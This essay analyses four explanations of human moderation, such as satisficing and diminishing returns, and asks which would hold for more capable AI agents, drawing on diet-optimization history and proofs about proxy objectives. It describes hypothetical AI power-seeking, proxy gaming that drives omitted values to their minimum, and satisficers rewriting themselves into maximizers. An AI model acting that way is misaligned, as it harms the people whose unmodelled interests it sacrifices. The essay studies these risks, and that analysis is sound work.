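# Why Humans Optimize Moderately: Four Explanations and What They Predict for More Capable Agents

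## Four explanations of moderation and what each predicts

Moderation means balancing several aims, stopping short of the best available option, or staying near familiar outcomes, instead of maximizing one quantity. Most people do all three in an ordinary year. A parent who also wants a promotion balances the two aims by giving some evenings to the children and some to the office. A couple selling a flat stop early when they accept a price they think good, though a higher one might well have found a buyer. A family that could afford to fly almost anywhere in August stays near the familiar by going back to the same lake. These behaviours can occur separately. For example, a stamp collector who puts every spare pound into stamps, but buys the first decent copy of each, stops early without balancing anything.

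Economists and moral philosophers have argued about moderation for decades. It became a question about artificial intelligence because a leading argument for AI catastrophe depends on capable agents being immoderate. The argument starts from what the philosopher Nick Bostrom called instrumental convergence, the idea that things like power, resources and self-preservation help with almost any final goal, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) retells Bostrom's best-known example, in which a superintelligent system with the goal of making paperclips does not stop until it has turned the whole universe, people included, into paperclips.

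Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, breaks the argument into three claims of increasing strength: that power would help agents achieve most of their goals, that they will therefore pursue it, and that they will pursue it so far that, if they succeed, humanity permanently loses control of its future. Thorstad uses bank robbery to show that the usefulness of something doesn't by itself determine how far an agent will go to get it. Money would help with many of Thorstad's goals, but Thorstad would not rob a bank even with a guarantee of getting away with it, because other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law matter too.

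Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay of January 2026 by the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, objects to the same step. Amodei thinks the argument hides an assumption that AI models are "monomaniacally focused on a single, coherent, narrow goal". (Amodei still counts misaligned AI as a real risk, partly because some strange behaviours will be focused and persistent, and because models' long-term coherence grows as they take on longer tasks.)

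Humans look like a counterexample to the assumption. They were the most capable general agents known before AI, and hardly any of them devote everything they have to a single goal. How reassuring this is depends on why they don't. If people are moderate because of what they want, an agent with similar wants could become far more capable and stay moderate. But if they are moderate because they are weak, slow or confused, we have no reason to expect moderation from an agent without those limitations.

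### Leaning towards an outcome without maximizing it

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* ("x-risk" means existential risk), Katja Grace (2022) asked what kind of goal-directedness the catastrophe argument needs. One precise kind is utility maximization, which means that an agent always does what scores highest, given its beliefs, on a fixed numerical ranking of outcomes. Such an agent has a reason to control anything that gives it leverage, and for many rankings that includes nearly everything.

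A system can favor an outcome in many circumstances without taking every effective opportunity to bring it about. Grace calls such systems pseudo-agents. Full maximization requires more computation than any physical system can perform, so by Grace's definition every real agent, human or machine, is at best a pseudo-agent. Some pseudo-agents are closer to maximizers than others. A thermostat that also controls the windows is closer than an ordinary thermostat, and a system that keeps a room at 68 degrees by upgrading the house, buying research and building a mining empire is much closer. Grace suspects that humans are not very close to full maximization, but still finds them enough like maximizers to be alarming.

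Grace adds a category of weak pseudo-agents, which act even less like maximizers than people do. A machine built from a huge number of reflexes of the form "if the body is in the hallway, move north" could reliably tidy a house. It would not look for strange new ways to tidy, and nothing would push it to become more single-minded.

Jenner and Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, accept this for easy aims, such as driving a car somewhere, but doubt that it holds for aims that all of humanity currently fails to achieve. Almost by definition, anything that reliably achieves such an aim must find new and strange ways to do it, and many of those involve acquiring resources or manipulating people. The disagreement is therefore partly about how hard the tasks will be.

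Pseudo-agency describes a pattern of behaviour without specifying its cause. Four explanations could account for an agent passing up a chance to advance its goal: it has other goals, it never looked for the chance, it is unsure the goal is worth pursuing, or taking the chance would have required too many resources.

### Four accounts of one working week

Take a freelance translator who works 36 hours a week and turns down further jobs.

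On the complete-objective account she is maximizing after all. What she maximizes has many terms (income, sleep, friends, health, the garden), and the best choice looks balanced because each term has diminishing returns: every further unit adds less value than the one before. A toy version shows the mechanism. Suppose she has 100 hours a week to divide between work, *w*, and everything else, *l*, and that the value of the week is 3√*w* + 4√*l*. The best split is the one where an extra hour would add equally much on either side:

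3 / (2√*w*) = 4 / (2√*l*)

This gives 36 hours of work and 64 of everything else. If household help frees another 50 hours, the best split becomes 54 and 96. Both amounts grow by the same proportion, so an agent with more of everything can still be moderate.

The best choice here is moderate only because of the square roots. If the value of the week were 3*w* + 4*l*, with no diminishing returns, she should not work at all. If the 3 were then raised to a 5, she should work all 100 hours. Economists call a best choice that puts everything into one option and keeps the rest at their minimum a corner solution. An agent can have several terms in its goal and still choose a corner solution.

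Thorstad's refusal to rob the bank fits this account. So does Heylighen's view that people have many evolved preferences rather than a single utility function, and that when one preference favours an extreme, the others restrain it. Heylighen would object to calling these preferences an objective, because they are often inconsistent and different situations activate different ones. But this account and Heylighen's view lead to similar predictions, because both attribute moderation to what people want.

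On the bounded-search account, the translator never found the best week and never tried to. Some years ago she wanted enough clients to cover the rent, a pension and a holiday. She found a mix that did this in 36 hours and stopped looking. The economist Herbert Simon called this satisficing, which means taking the first option that meets a set standard, known as the aspiration level. In the toy version above, a 50–50 split is 14 hours away from the best one but loses only about 1 percent of the value, so even if searching took little effort, she would be justified in leaving things as they are.

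Schmidtz (1992), in *Rationality within Reason*, distinguishes two reasons for ending a search. A careful optimizer stops when the expected gain from looking further no longer justifies the resources it would take. A satisficer stops because the current option is good enough, without making that calculation. Both might stop at the same option. If searching took no resources, the optimizer would resume immediately, but the satisficer would resume only after raising the standard for what is good enough. Schmidtz notes that standards tend to rise with expectations.

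She may also be hedging. Perhaps she can't tell whether she cares more about her career or her free time, or suspects that she will care about different things at fifty. On the value-uncertainty account, working 36 hours preserves her career and leaves her some free time, whichever turns out to matter more to her. A person who avoids staking everything on one moral answer because she is unsure what is right is hedging in the same way.

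In the missing-options account, the least flattering of the four, she would gladly do something extreme but has no feasible way to do it. Clients won't pay ten times her fee, she can't physically sustain 90-hour weeks, and the law and her competitors keep her from monopolizing translation. *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, tests professed lack of ambition with a thought experiment. Someone with no grand ambitions gets a lamp with a friendly genie that reliably gives people what they actually want and lists the side effects in advance. Would that person really decline to wipe out malaria? Yudkowsky and Soares expect that many could be talked into it, and conclude that people who look unambitious often just find large changes too much trouble.

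Grace makes a similar point about world domination. Taking over the universe would help a little with almost any goal, including Grace's own hope for a good romance, but it would take so much effort that the idea is laughable for nearly every human purpose. Thorstad disagrees about the reason, and thinks most people would find ruling the world unappealing even if they expected to succeed. Both explanations fit the fact that very few people try. They predict different behavior only if taking over becomes easier.

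### A case that seems to fit none of the four

In *Moderation, Rationality, and Virtue* (1985), the philosopher Michael Slote describes an office worker in mid-afternoon, neither hungry nor full, with a refrigerator of free snacks beside the desk. The worker would enjoy a snack but doesn't take one. The worker isn't on a diet, a snack wouldn't spoil dinner, and the snacks are within reach and don't have to be searched for. Slote interprets this as knowingly turning down something better because things are already good enough, and he sees nothing irrational in it.

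Slote also considers the objection that a worker who declines the snack may not regard it as a good thing just then, and so is still maximizing, on a richer idea of what is good. Slote responds with fairy tales in which someone with a single wish asks only for enough money to live comfortably. A person who words the wish like that plainly knows that more was available and would have been better. Slote grants that some wishers may fear that great wealth would corrupt them, but sees no reason to insist that all of them do.

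Whether this is really a form of maximization is a real question in the theory of rationality, but it matters less for the predictions. A satiable preference, meaning one that a limited amount of resources can fully satisfy, stays satisfied as the agent grows richer or smarter. I therefore include it in the complete-objective account, as a term whose value stops rising once the preference is satisfied.

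### Three ways of becoming more capable

"More capable" can mean at least three different changes. An agent can gain resources and options, as the translator would if she inherited money or a foreign market opened to her. It can search better, finding and comparing options faster or with less effort, as she would with a program that ranked every job on offer in a minute. Or it can come to know its own values better, as she might if she took a year's leave and found that she hardly missed the work.

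The table gives what should happen to moderation under each change, taking each account as the whole explanation.

| Account | More resources and options | Better search | Better knowledge of own values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete-objective | Survives, if the terms have diminishing returns and cover the new options | Survives, on the same two conditions | Survives, on the same two conditions; the balance may shift |
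| Bounded-search | Little change while search stays costly | Erodes | Little change |
| Value-uncertainty | Little change | Little change | Erodes, unless nothing can resolve the uncertainty |
| Missing-options | Erodes | Erodes where search turns up affordable routes to extremes | Little change |

The conditions in the top row are hard to meet, especially the one about new options. Suppose a drug lets the translator work through the night but damages her memory in old age. If her objective contains no term for her memory, she counts only the extra hours and takes the drug every night. Leaving something important out of an objective does little harm while every available option happens to be tolerable in that respect, but new options may not be. Better search can cause the same problem without any change in the world, by finding options that were previously overlooked. Arbital's *Missing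 the weird alternative*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, gives the example of a system that has to produce as many smiles as possible and gets the most by making them very small. People don't think to rule out that plan because it doesn't occur to them, since tiny molecular objects rarely solve problems in their experience.

Search may never become good enough to erode moderation completely. Heylighen argues that any realistic situation involves more possible actions and consequences than any physical computer could work through, however fast. This is a good reason to think nobody will find the very best option, but a weaker reason to expect moderation, because an agent that examines a million options will usually choose a less ordinary one than an agent that examines ten, even if it comes nowhere near examining them all.

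A satisficer may produce a maximizer even without better search of its own. In *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011), Stuart Armstrong argued that an agent able to rewrite itself will often find that the easiest way to meet its standard is to become a maximizer. In an example that a reader supplied and Armstrong took up, Sally wants an expected nine paperclips from a game show. If she loses a coin toss, she gets eight. If she wins, the host offers her nine, and then ten if she refuses the nine. As a satisficer she will accept the nine, so before the toss she can expect only 8.5, which is below her standard. As a maximizer she would hold out for the ten and could expect nine, so she rewrites herself. Yudkowsky and Soares give a more everyday version, in which a lazy person sees the chance to build a hard-working servant and takes it.

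Other readers of Armstrong's post replied that the problem depends on whether Sally's limit is on what she wants or only on her effort. If a tenth paperclip has no value to her, she gains nothing by rewriting herself. That seems right, and she would then no longer belong in the bounded-search row. A limit on what an agent wants can survive improvements that might remove a limit on effort alone. But a limited want is not necessarily harmless to pursue, since an agent that wants exactly nine paperclips might still take extreme steps to make sure it has them.

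The prediction in the value-uncertainty row also depends on what the translator learns about her values. Once she knows them, she no longer has a reason to hedge, but if she values several things with diminishing returns, she still stays at 36 hours. She changes her life only if she learns that she values one thing much more than the others. Some of her uncertainty may never be resolved. Her past choices fit a love of free time and a dislike of clients equally well, and more choices of the same kind won't show which is right. Moral uncertainty may be even harder to resolve, since it is unclear what observation would answer a moral question.

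All four accounts can be partly true of the same person, and even of the same decision. The translator may have many aims, a rough standard, some doubts about her future self and no tempting offers, and her 36 hours would look the same whichever of these mattered most. Even a detailed description of moderate behaviour therefore does little to distinguish the accounts. It is more useful to look at cases where one factor changes and the others stay roughly the same.

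Such cases rarely test one explanation alone. If the translator inherits a fortune and then does something extreme, that supports the missing-options account, but only if the money came quickly and little else came with it. An heir who has also hired advisers and spent two years reflecting has gained on all three counts. If she inherits and her behavior doesn't change, that counts against the missing-options account only if she was held back by a lack of money, since a fortune doesn't remove her physical limits and may do little about legal ones.

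## The cheapest adequate diet and the cost of leaving terms out

If people are moderate because their objective has many terms, then removing terms should make the best choice more extreme. Food is a good test because the objective can change while the shops and prices stay the same. In 1945 the economist George Stigler published a calculation whose only objective was to minimize cost. He looked for the cheapest year's supply of food, chosen from 77 foods at retail prices, that met nine minimum requirements (calories, protein, calcium, iron and five vitamins).

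### Five foods for forty dollars

Stigler's answer was that an adult could get through the year on five foods costing $39.93 at August 1939 prices: 370 pounds of wheat flour, 285 pounds of dried navy beans, 111 pounds of cabbage, 23 pounds of spinach and 57 cans of evaporated milk. He knew of no direct way to find the exact minimum, so he crossed off foods that some combination of other foods beat in every respect and then experimented with the rest. For this reason, the University of Cambridge's *History of the Diet Problem* calls the result an educated guess.

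Stigler's guess was very good. Two years later the mathematician George Dantzig needed a test for his new simplex method, a general procedure for finding a maximum or minimum when everything in the problem is linear, meaning here that twice as much flour costs twice as much and supplies twice the calories. Jack Laderman of the US National Bureau of Standards gave the calculation to nine clerks with desk calculators, who spent a total of about 120 working days on it and arrived at $39.69. Stigler had missed the true minimum by 24 cents. The exact solution also has five foods, with beef liver in place of the evaporated milk.

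The lists are short for a mathematical reason that has nothing to do with nutrition. Say that a requirement binds when the diet meets it exactly, and suppose that a diet contains six foods while only five requirements bind. Because six amounts can vary and only five totals must stay fixed, the shopper can always adjust the amounts slightly without changing those totals. If the adjustment changed the cost, then either it or its opposite would save money, and the diet wouldn't be the cheapest. In a cheapest diet, the adjustment must therefore leave the cost unchanged, and the shopper can continue it until one food drops out of the diet or a sixth requirement binds. So there is always a cheapest diet with no more foods than binding requirements. With 16 requirements and the prices of July 1975, for example, the cheapest diet has seven foods. It meets seven requirements exactly and exceeds the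 other nine, vitamin B12 by a factor of three.

Upper limits on single foods are constraints too. NEOS Guide's *The Diet Problem*, a teaching page on optimization, has an example with three foods and a maximum of ten servings of each. Bread is the cheapest source of calories and milk is the next cheapest, so the optimal menu includes ten servings of each. Then 1.94 servings of corn bring the total to 2,000 calories. Nothing in the objective favors variety. The menu is a little more varied than bread alone because the limits rule out more bread, so this moderation comes from missing options.

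### What people add to the objective

Hardly anyone eats like this by choice. Timothy Taylor quotes Stigler's explanation in *When George Dantzig Optimized His Personal Diet Problem* (Conversable Economist, 2025). The low-cost diets that professional dieticians drew up at the time cost two or three times as much as Stigler's, because they allowed for taste, variety, the prestige of certain foods and other matters of custom. This illustrates the complete-objective account, since flour and beans are no longer the best choice once the objective includes these missing terms. Stigler himself wrote that "no one recommends these diets for anyone, let alone everyone", and pointed out that a slightly larger budget buys much more variety.

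The other accounts explain this less well. A lack of options can't be the reason people eat varied food, since the extreme diet was cheaper than what they were eating and ordinary shops sold the ingredients. The effort of searching is a poor explanation once someone has published the answer. Uncertainty explains somewhat more. Stigler thought science was a long way from knowing exactly which nutrients people need, so variety is partly insurance against an undiscovered deficiency. But this is uncertainty about what keeps a body healthy, not about what the eater values, and it doesn't explain why anyone pays extra for prestige.

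The missing terms are hard to specify, even when they are easy to name. A later version of the problem, using 1972–73 prices, included explicit rules for palatability. Its shopping list for a married couple still cost only a third as much as the US Department of Agriculture's "low-cost" plan. The rules may have missed much of what people want from a meal, which seems at least as likely as the official plan being extravagant.

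The method has had more success with animals. INFORMS's *Updated Study Shows Baseline Annual Diet Costs Less for Women Than Men* (2000), a press release from the professional society for operations research, puts the minimum yearly cost at $651.27 for a man and $535.27 for a woman at 1998 prices. It acknowledges that people can't follow the results literally, but says the technique is very valuable for mixing chicken and cattle feed. A farmer who considers only cost and nutrition leaves out little that matters to the farmer, though may leave out things that matter to the animals.

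### Dantzig's supper

In the early 1950s Dantzig was working at the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California, when his doctor told him to lose weight. He decided to let the institute's computer choose his meals. He disliked being hungry on diets, so instead of minimizing cost, he told the computer to maximize the feeling of fullness on fewer than 1,500 calories a day. He measured fullness by the weight of each food minus the weight of its water. He entered data for more than 500 foods into the computer and asked his wife, Anne, to cook whatever meals it chose.

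By his own account, which he published in 1990, the first menu was odd but conceivable, apart from 500 gallons of vinegar. His data listed vinegar as a weak acid containing no water, so by his measure it was extremely filling. He decided that vinegar was not a food. The next menu called for 200 bouillon cubes a day. Dantzig tried four of them in a cup of hot water at breakfast, spat out the brine and set a limit of three. Then the computer recommended two pounds of bran a day, and Anne set a limit on bran. The following menu was nearly the same, except that two pounds of blackstrap molasses had taken the place of the bran. At this point Anne lost patience, took a few good ideas from the printouts and put him on a diet of her own, on which he lost 22 pounds. (The quantities may have grown a little in forty years of retelling.)

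Each new limit ruled out one absurd diet but led to another because the objective stayed the same. Once bran was restricted, the computer selected the next best way to raise the score. The vinegar resulted from a data error rather than an omitted term. One number among 500 foods was wrong, and the error gave vinegar a high score. The bouillon cubes do show an omitted term, the harm from too much salt. When Dantzig asked his doctor why the official nutritional requirements set no upper limit on salt, the doctor replied that most people had enough sense not to eat too much. The requirements were complete enough for someone choosing among ordinary suppers because they relied on that person's judgment for the rest, but Dantzig had taken that judgment out of the process.

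### A general result

Dantzig's problem arises in many settings besides diets. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes the world by *L* attributes that a person cares about, where more of each is better. Resources are limited, so a state of the world is feasible only if a cost function *C*, which rises with every attribute, is at most zero. Each attribute also has a floor, the lowest level it can reach. The person gives the work to a robot whose objective, the proxy, includes only some of the *L* attributes and rises with each of those.

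They prove in Theorem 1 that if the robot's changes to the world settle at a final state, every omitted attribute is at its floor in that state. If an omitted attribute were still above its floor, the robot could lower it slightly and spend the freed resources on raising an attribute that the proxy includes. The new state would be feasible and have a higher proxy score, so the earlier state could not have been final. This happens even if the robot has no hostility towards the omitted attributes, because they use resources that could raise the proxy score.

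In their example, a company designing a content recommendation system cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Total value is the sum of the four. To model users' finite attention, the example limits the sum of the squares of the four attributes to 100. We also assume here that no attribute can fall below zero. With all four attributes in the objective, the best state has 5 of each, since 4 × 5² = 100, for a total of 20. A proxy that includes only revenue and engagement quality leads to about 7.07 of each and none of the other two, for a total of about 14.1. In general, maximizing the sum of *m* of the four attributes gives a total of 10√*m*, so leaving out one attribute reduces total value by about 13 percent and leaving out three reduces it by half.

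Whether 14.1 is a failure depends on the company's starting total. If each attribute began at 3, the total was 12, and optimizing the incomplete objective raised it. If each began at 4, the total was 16, and the company would have done better to leave the system off.

Theorem 2 gives the condition under which the loss has no limit. The condition is that, for every level of value *u*, however low, the states that the cost function allows and that are worth at least *u* form a compact set. Loosely, going far enough in any direction leads to a state that the cost function rules out or that is worth less than *u*. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the condition holds exactly when, for any *u*, any incomplete proxy, and any attribute it omits, there is some floor such that, if the attribute can fall below it, maximizing the proxy drives true value down to *u* or lower.

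A two-attribute example in Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* illustrates the role of the floors. True value is *x* + *y*, a state is feasible if 2^*x* + 2^*y* is at most 20, and the proxy is *x* alone. The best feasible state has about 3.32 of each, for a total of 6.64. If *y* can't go below 0, maximizing *x* pushes *y* to 0 and raises *x* to 4.25, for a total of 4.25. If the floor is −10 instead, maximizing *x* lowers *y* by another ten units to raise *x* by less than a tenth of a unit, to 4.32. The total falls to −5.68.

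Neth thinks the compactness condition is too weak in one way and too strong in another. It doesn't show that maximizing a proxy makes anything worse in a world where the floors are high. It also excludes any scale of value that has a worst possible level, although people with such values can suffer from bad proxies too. Neth proposes a more modest condition, that some omitted attribute is above its floor now and every feasible state in which it hits the floor is worse than the present one. If that holds, maximizing the proxy must eventually leave things worse than they were. In the two-attribute example, the condition holds for someone who starts with 3 of each attribute, but not for someone who starts with 2 of each. It seems to hold for most things people care about. For example, a department that publishes papers of some significance would be worse off if their significance fell to nothing,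 however many it published.

These results describe where maximization ends, but they don't show how soon the damage starts. Experiments suggest it can start well before the end. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024) trained simple artificial agents on imperfect proxies and found that, past a critical point, further optimization often lowered performance on the true objective.

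One remedy is to keep changing the proxy, as the Dantzigs kept adding limits. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's version, the person tells the robot at each step to trade between the attribute that currently matters most per unit of resources and the one that matters least, while everything else stays fixed. They show that, under some further assumptions about the shape of *U* (true value) and *C*, this process converges on the best state. Neth objects that the person would have to measure every attribute and know how much each one matters, and that anyone who could do so would hardly need a proxy.

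### Complete but still extreme

Without diminishing returns, the translator would choose a corner solution even with nothing left out of her objective. The terms needn't differ much in value for this to happen. Suppose someone cares about exactly two things, *a* and *b*, has ten units of resources to divide between them, and maximizes

*a* + 0.99*b*, where *a* + *b* ≤ 10.

The best choice is ten units of *a* and none of *b*. It beats an even split by only half a percent (10 against 9.95), but a maximizer still chooses it. This problem has the same structure as the diet problem, with one binding constraint on resources, so the solution includes only one item.

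Square roots would restore the balance here, as they did for the translator. With √*a* + 0.99√*b*, the best split is about 5.05 to 4.95. A curved trade-off can also restore it. If we keep the original linear objective but limit *a*² + *b*² to at most 100, each further unit of *a* requires giving up more *b* than the one before, and the best choice is about 7.11 of *a* and 7.04 of *b*. The recommender example works in this second way, because its value function is a plain sum and all the balance comes from the limit on attention.

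For predictions about more capable agents it matters a great deal which of the two is at work. Diminishing returns in what an agent values go wherever the agent goes. A curved trade-off belongs to the agent's circumstances, and technology can straighten it. A violinist may stop after four hours of practice because tired hands learn little in the fifth. If a drug removed the fatigue, she would stop at four hours only if she also wanted the rest of her day. (How well a balance of many terms holds up when resources grow is something lottery winners can tell us more about than diets can.)

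Curved values and trade-offs make an agent with a complete objective moderate, but they also make it dangerous to leave a term out of that objective. When the best choice is an extreme one anyway, the omission may do no harm. Neth gives the example of a true value of *x* + 2*y* with *x* + *y* at most 5. An agent whose proxy includes only *y* puts everything into *y*, which is also the best choice under the complete objective. With curved values or trade-offs, the omission does harm because an agent with the complete objective would have kept some of everything. One set of conditions that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give for their second theorem is roughly that value and resource use are each a sum of separate terms, one per attribute, and that each attribute adds less value per unit of resources as it grows.

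### Options nobody has met before

The memory-damaging drug exposed a gap in the translator's objective, and such gaps are hard to find in advance. If an omitted term has about the same value in all the familiar options, including it would not change their ranking, so no amount of experience choosing among them will reveal the gap. For example, ordinary suppers vary too little in salt to show that the official requirements lack a limit on it. That gap shows only when a person or program proposes diets whose salt content varies by a factor of a hundred.

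Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued that human values as a whole are fragile in this sense. In Grace's summary of the argument, leaving a single thing out of a description of what people want can lead to a future very far from what they want. If the description omits boredom, for instance, the best future might consist of one perfect moment repeated forever. Boredom is easy to forget because nobody today has the option of repeating a perfect moment endlessly.

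The philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out that this argument isn't specific to machines, so it should also apply to differences between people. A classical utilitarian wants the greatest possible surplus of happiness over suffering, while a negative utilitarian wants only to reduce suffering. They would agree on what to do about nearly every hospital and famine, but with unlimited power the first would fill the universe with bliss and the second would be content to leave it empty. If any slight difference in values ruins the outcome, then most people would be about as bad for one another as a paperclip maximizer once they had unlimited power and had worked their values into a consistent system. Carlsmith expects that a great many people would do much better than that, but the usual argument for fragility gives no reason to exempt them. He adds that people get along partly because nobody has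 enough power to test whether their differences would be this harmful.

One possible reason for the exemption is that most people's objectives include a term for what other people want. Such a term covers many new options at once. Someone who cares about her neighbor's wishes doesn't need to foresee everything he might object to if she can ask him.

Grace objects to the fragility argument. A person writing down human values from memory might leave out a whole term, as a child drawing a face might forget the nose. Systems that learn from large numbers of examples make different mistakes. In 2022 Grace looked at faces generated by such a system and found almost none with anything blatantly wrong. If machines learned values as well as they had learned faces, their errors would be small and spread over everything. Grace also points out that people seem to learn much of what they value from examples,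 so differences between people's values may come from the same sort of imperfect learning and could be about as large as the machines' errors.

There is a simple proof that small errors are harmless if they really are small everywhere. A reader's comment on the forum version of *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* sketches it. Let *u* be the true value of an option and *p* the proxy's estimate, and suppose that the two never differ by more than *e*. Let *x* be the option that the proxy ranks highest and *y* the one that is truly best. Then

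*u*(*x*) ≥ *p*(*x*) − *e* ≥ *p*(*y*) − *e* ≥ *u*(*y*) − 2*e*.

The middle step holds because the proxy ranks *x* at least as high as *y*. So if the proxy is never wrong by more than one point on a scale of a hundred, maximizing it loses at most two points, no matter how powerful the maximizer is. This rules out the strongest version of the fragility claim, that even a tiny error is fatal.

A proxy that is accurate on average, but not everywhere, can still mislead an agent that searches widely. Suppose a proxy scores a million options correctly except for one worthless option, which it scores at 1,000 on a scale that should stop at 100. The average error is a thousandth of a point. An agent that examines ten options at random has a 1 in 100,000 chance of finding the bad one, while an agent that examines all million is certain to choose it. Dantzig's vinegar was a mistake of this kind. His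 numbers may have been fine for nearly every other food, but the error on vinegar was enough to spoil the diet.

Grace's faces are therefore weaker evidence than they look. They show that a typical output of a learning system resembles the examples it learned from, but a maximizer searches for the highest-scoring option, which may be one the examples gave no guidance about. Neth mentions 2023 experiments by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton in which the objective was itself a learned model. True performance still rose at first and then fell as optimization continued, so learning an objective from examples doesn't remove the problem by itself.

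The remaining dispute is about generalization, meaning whether an objective that is nearly right about familiar options stays nearly right about unfamiliar ones. In a well-known and possibly apocryphal story, British officials in India paid a bounty for dead cobras, and people began breeding cobras to collect it. The number of dead cobras was a good measure of progress when the only way to get one was to kill a wild one, but it became worthless once people bred them. How often learned values will fail like this is an empirical question that neither the theorems nor the faces settle.

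Human values do seem to generalize fairly well to options whose faults show up at once. Dantzig had presumably never drunk four bouillon cubes in one cup before, but he rejected them after one mouthful. Tasting the food would not have protected him from a diet that was only moderately too salty, because it might have tasted good for the thirty years it took to damage his heart. Immediate feedback is an even weaker safeguard when the damage happens to somebody else.

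## A laboratory search task and stopping at good enough

Finding the exact cheapest diet took far more work than anyone planning her own meals would do, and most decisions are harder to calculate than a diet. So even a person whose objective includes everything she cares about may choose something moderate, because she stops looking before she finds anything extreme. If that is the whole explanation, people should choose more extreme options as search gets easier. Whether they do depends on how they decide when to stop.

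### Simon's model

In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Simon set out to replace the "economic man" of textbooks, who knows his options, can rank every outcome and can calculate which option is best. Simon saw no evidence that people perform these calculations in choices of any complexity, or even that they could. His simplest replacement sorts outcomes into two classes, satisfactory and unsatisfactory. For example, someone selling a house who regards $15,000 as acceptable only has to check whether each offer reaches that price and take the first one that does.

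An obvious objection is that any sensible seller would prefer $25,000 to $16,000, even if both are satisfactory. Simon replied that she may never face that choice, because offers often arrive one at a time and she must accept or refuse each before seeing the next. He added that sorting offers into only two classes, satisfactory and unsatisfactory, can be a fair approximation if money has steeply diminishing returns for her. These replies have different consequences for a seller who gets better at searching. If she takes $16,000 only because offers come one at a time, an agent who collects ten offers in an afternoon will change what she does, but if she has little use for the extra $9,000, the agent will make less difference.

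The method greatly reduces calculation. Simon tried it on two chess positions from the middle of a game, looking for a move that led to a clearly won position instead of the best move. Eight further moves by each player allow about 10²⁴ legal sequences, but he needed to examine fewer than 100.

Stopping at good enough also works when a person has several aims at once. In Simon's example, a person compares jobs by salary, climate, pleasantness and prestige. She can set a standard for each and take the first job that meets all four. Her choice will look balanced, although she never worked out how much salary a better climate is worth. A balance that appears to come from diminishing returns can therefore come from setting a minimum standard for each aim.

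Simon proposed as "a vague principle" that a person's aspiration level, her standard for what is good enough, rises when she finds satisfactory options easily and falls when she has trouble finding them. She can also adjust how widely she looks, considering fewer options when good ones come easily. Simon thought that organisms differ in how much they rely on each adjustment, so his model doesn't predict whether easier search will make an agent choosier or just let it finish sooner.

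Simon's second paper, in 1956, dealt with the environment in which an organism chooses. In *Models of Environment*, Miłkowski (2016) counts this environment among the most important factors in Simon's theory. Simon (1978) looked back on both papers in his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, and suggested that standards that keep adapting might in the long run lead to the same choices as optimal search, once the cost of searching is included. If so, an adaptive satisficer will respond to cheaper search much as an optimal searcher does.

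### When another look is worth its cost

Suppose that each look costs *c* and reveals one option, whose value *X* comes at random from a distribution the searcher knows. She can go back to anything she has already seen, and the best of it is worth *x*. Another look helps only if *X* turns out higher than *x*. Its expected gain is therefore the average of *X* − *x*, counting every case where *X* is lower as zero. The higher *x* already is, the smaller this gain. It equals the cost at one particular value, *R*:

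E[max(*X* − *R*, 0)] = *c*

She should keep looking while she holds less than *R* and stop once she holds *R* or more. She doesn't have to plan several looks ahead, because she will hold at least as much after the next look as she does now, so if one more look isn't worth its cost, later ones won't be either. Ferguson's *Applications. Markov Models*, a textbook chapter on stopping problems, shows that the same rule is best when refused offers are lost, as they usually are in a house sale.

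Take values spread evenly from 0 to 1. The next option beats *x* with probability 1 − *x*, and when it does, the average improvement is (1 − *x*)/2. The expected gain is the product of the two, (1 − *x*)²/2. Setting this equal to *c* gives

*R* = 1 − √(2*c*).

If a look costs 0.02, she should hold out for 0.8, which takes five looks on average. If it costs 0.0002, she should hold out for 0.98, which takes fifty.

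Now suppose that the values have an exponential distribution with mean 1, so that most options are poor but nothing caps the best ones. The chance of beating *x* is *e*^(−*x*), and the average improvement is always 1, however high *x* already is. The rule becomes *e*^(−*R*) = *c*, or

*R* = ln(1/*c*),

which rises without limit as *c* falls. It rises slowly, though, by about 4.6 for every hundredfold fall in cost. With a heavier tail it can rise much faster. If the chance that an option exceeds *x* is 1/*x*³ (for *x* above 1), the expected gain is 1/(2*x*²), and *R* = 1/√(2*c*).

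| Cost of a look | *R*, values even from 0 to 1 | *R*, exponential values | *R*, heavy-tailed values | Fixed standard of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.8 | 3.9 | 5 | 0.8 |
| 0.0002 | 0.98 | 8.5 | 50 | 0.8 |
| 0.000002 | 0.998 | 13.1 | 500 | 0.8 |

How far moderation declines as search gets easier therefore depends on how good the options can get. Offers for a flat have a practical ceiling, and a seller who searched sensibly was already close to it. Ways of making a fortune may have no such ceiling, in which case an optimal searcher will hold out for increasingly unusual ones as search gets easier.

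A satisficer with a fixed aspiration level behaves differently. Suppose that values are spread evenly and her standard is 0.8. While a look costs 0.02, nobody could tell her apart from an optimal searcher, since both take five looks and end up with 0.9 on average. When the cost falls to 0.0002, the optimal searcher moves up to 0.98. She still stops at 0.8 after five looks, and the only change is that her whole search costs 0.001 instead of 0.1. (A daily income target, of the kind economists have looked for among New York taxi drivers, would be a fixed standard like this.)

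All of this assumes that the searcher knows the distribution. Simon showed that the house seller's best acceptance price on each day is the amount she can expect to get if she refuses that day's offers and sets her prices optimally from then on. He pointed out that she would need almost complete information about future offers to calculate it, and he expected a real seller to start high, watch what people offered and adjust. In *Satisficing*, a survey of more than sixty years of research, Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs (2022) conclude that satisficing typically does worse than optimizing under risk, where the odds are known, but can be highly effective under uncertainty. An agent that only searches faster may therefore still do well to satisfice, at least until it has searched enough to learn the distribution.

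### Prizes written as sums

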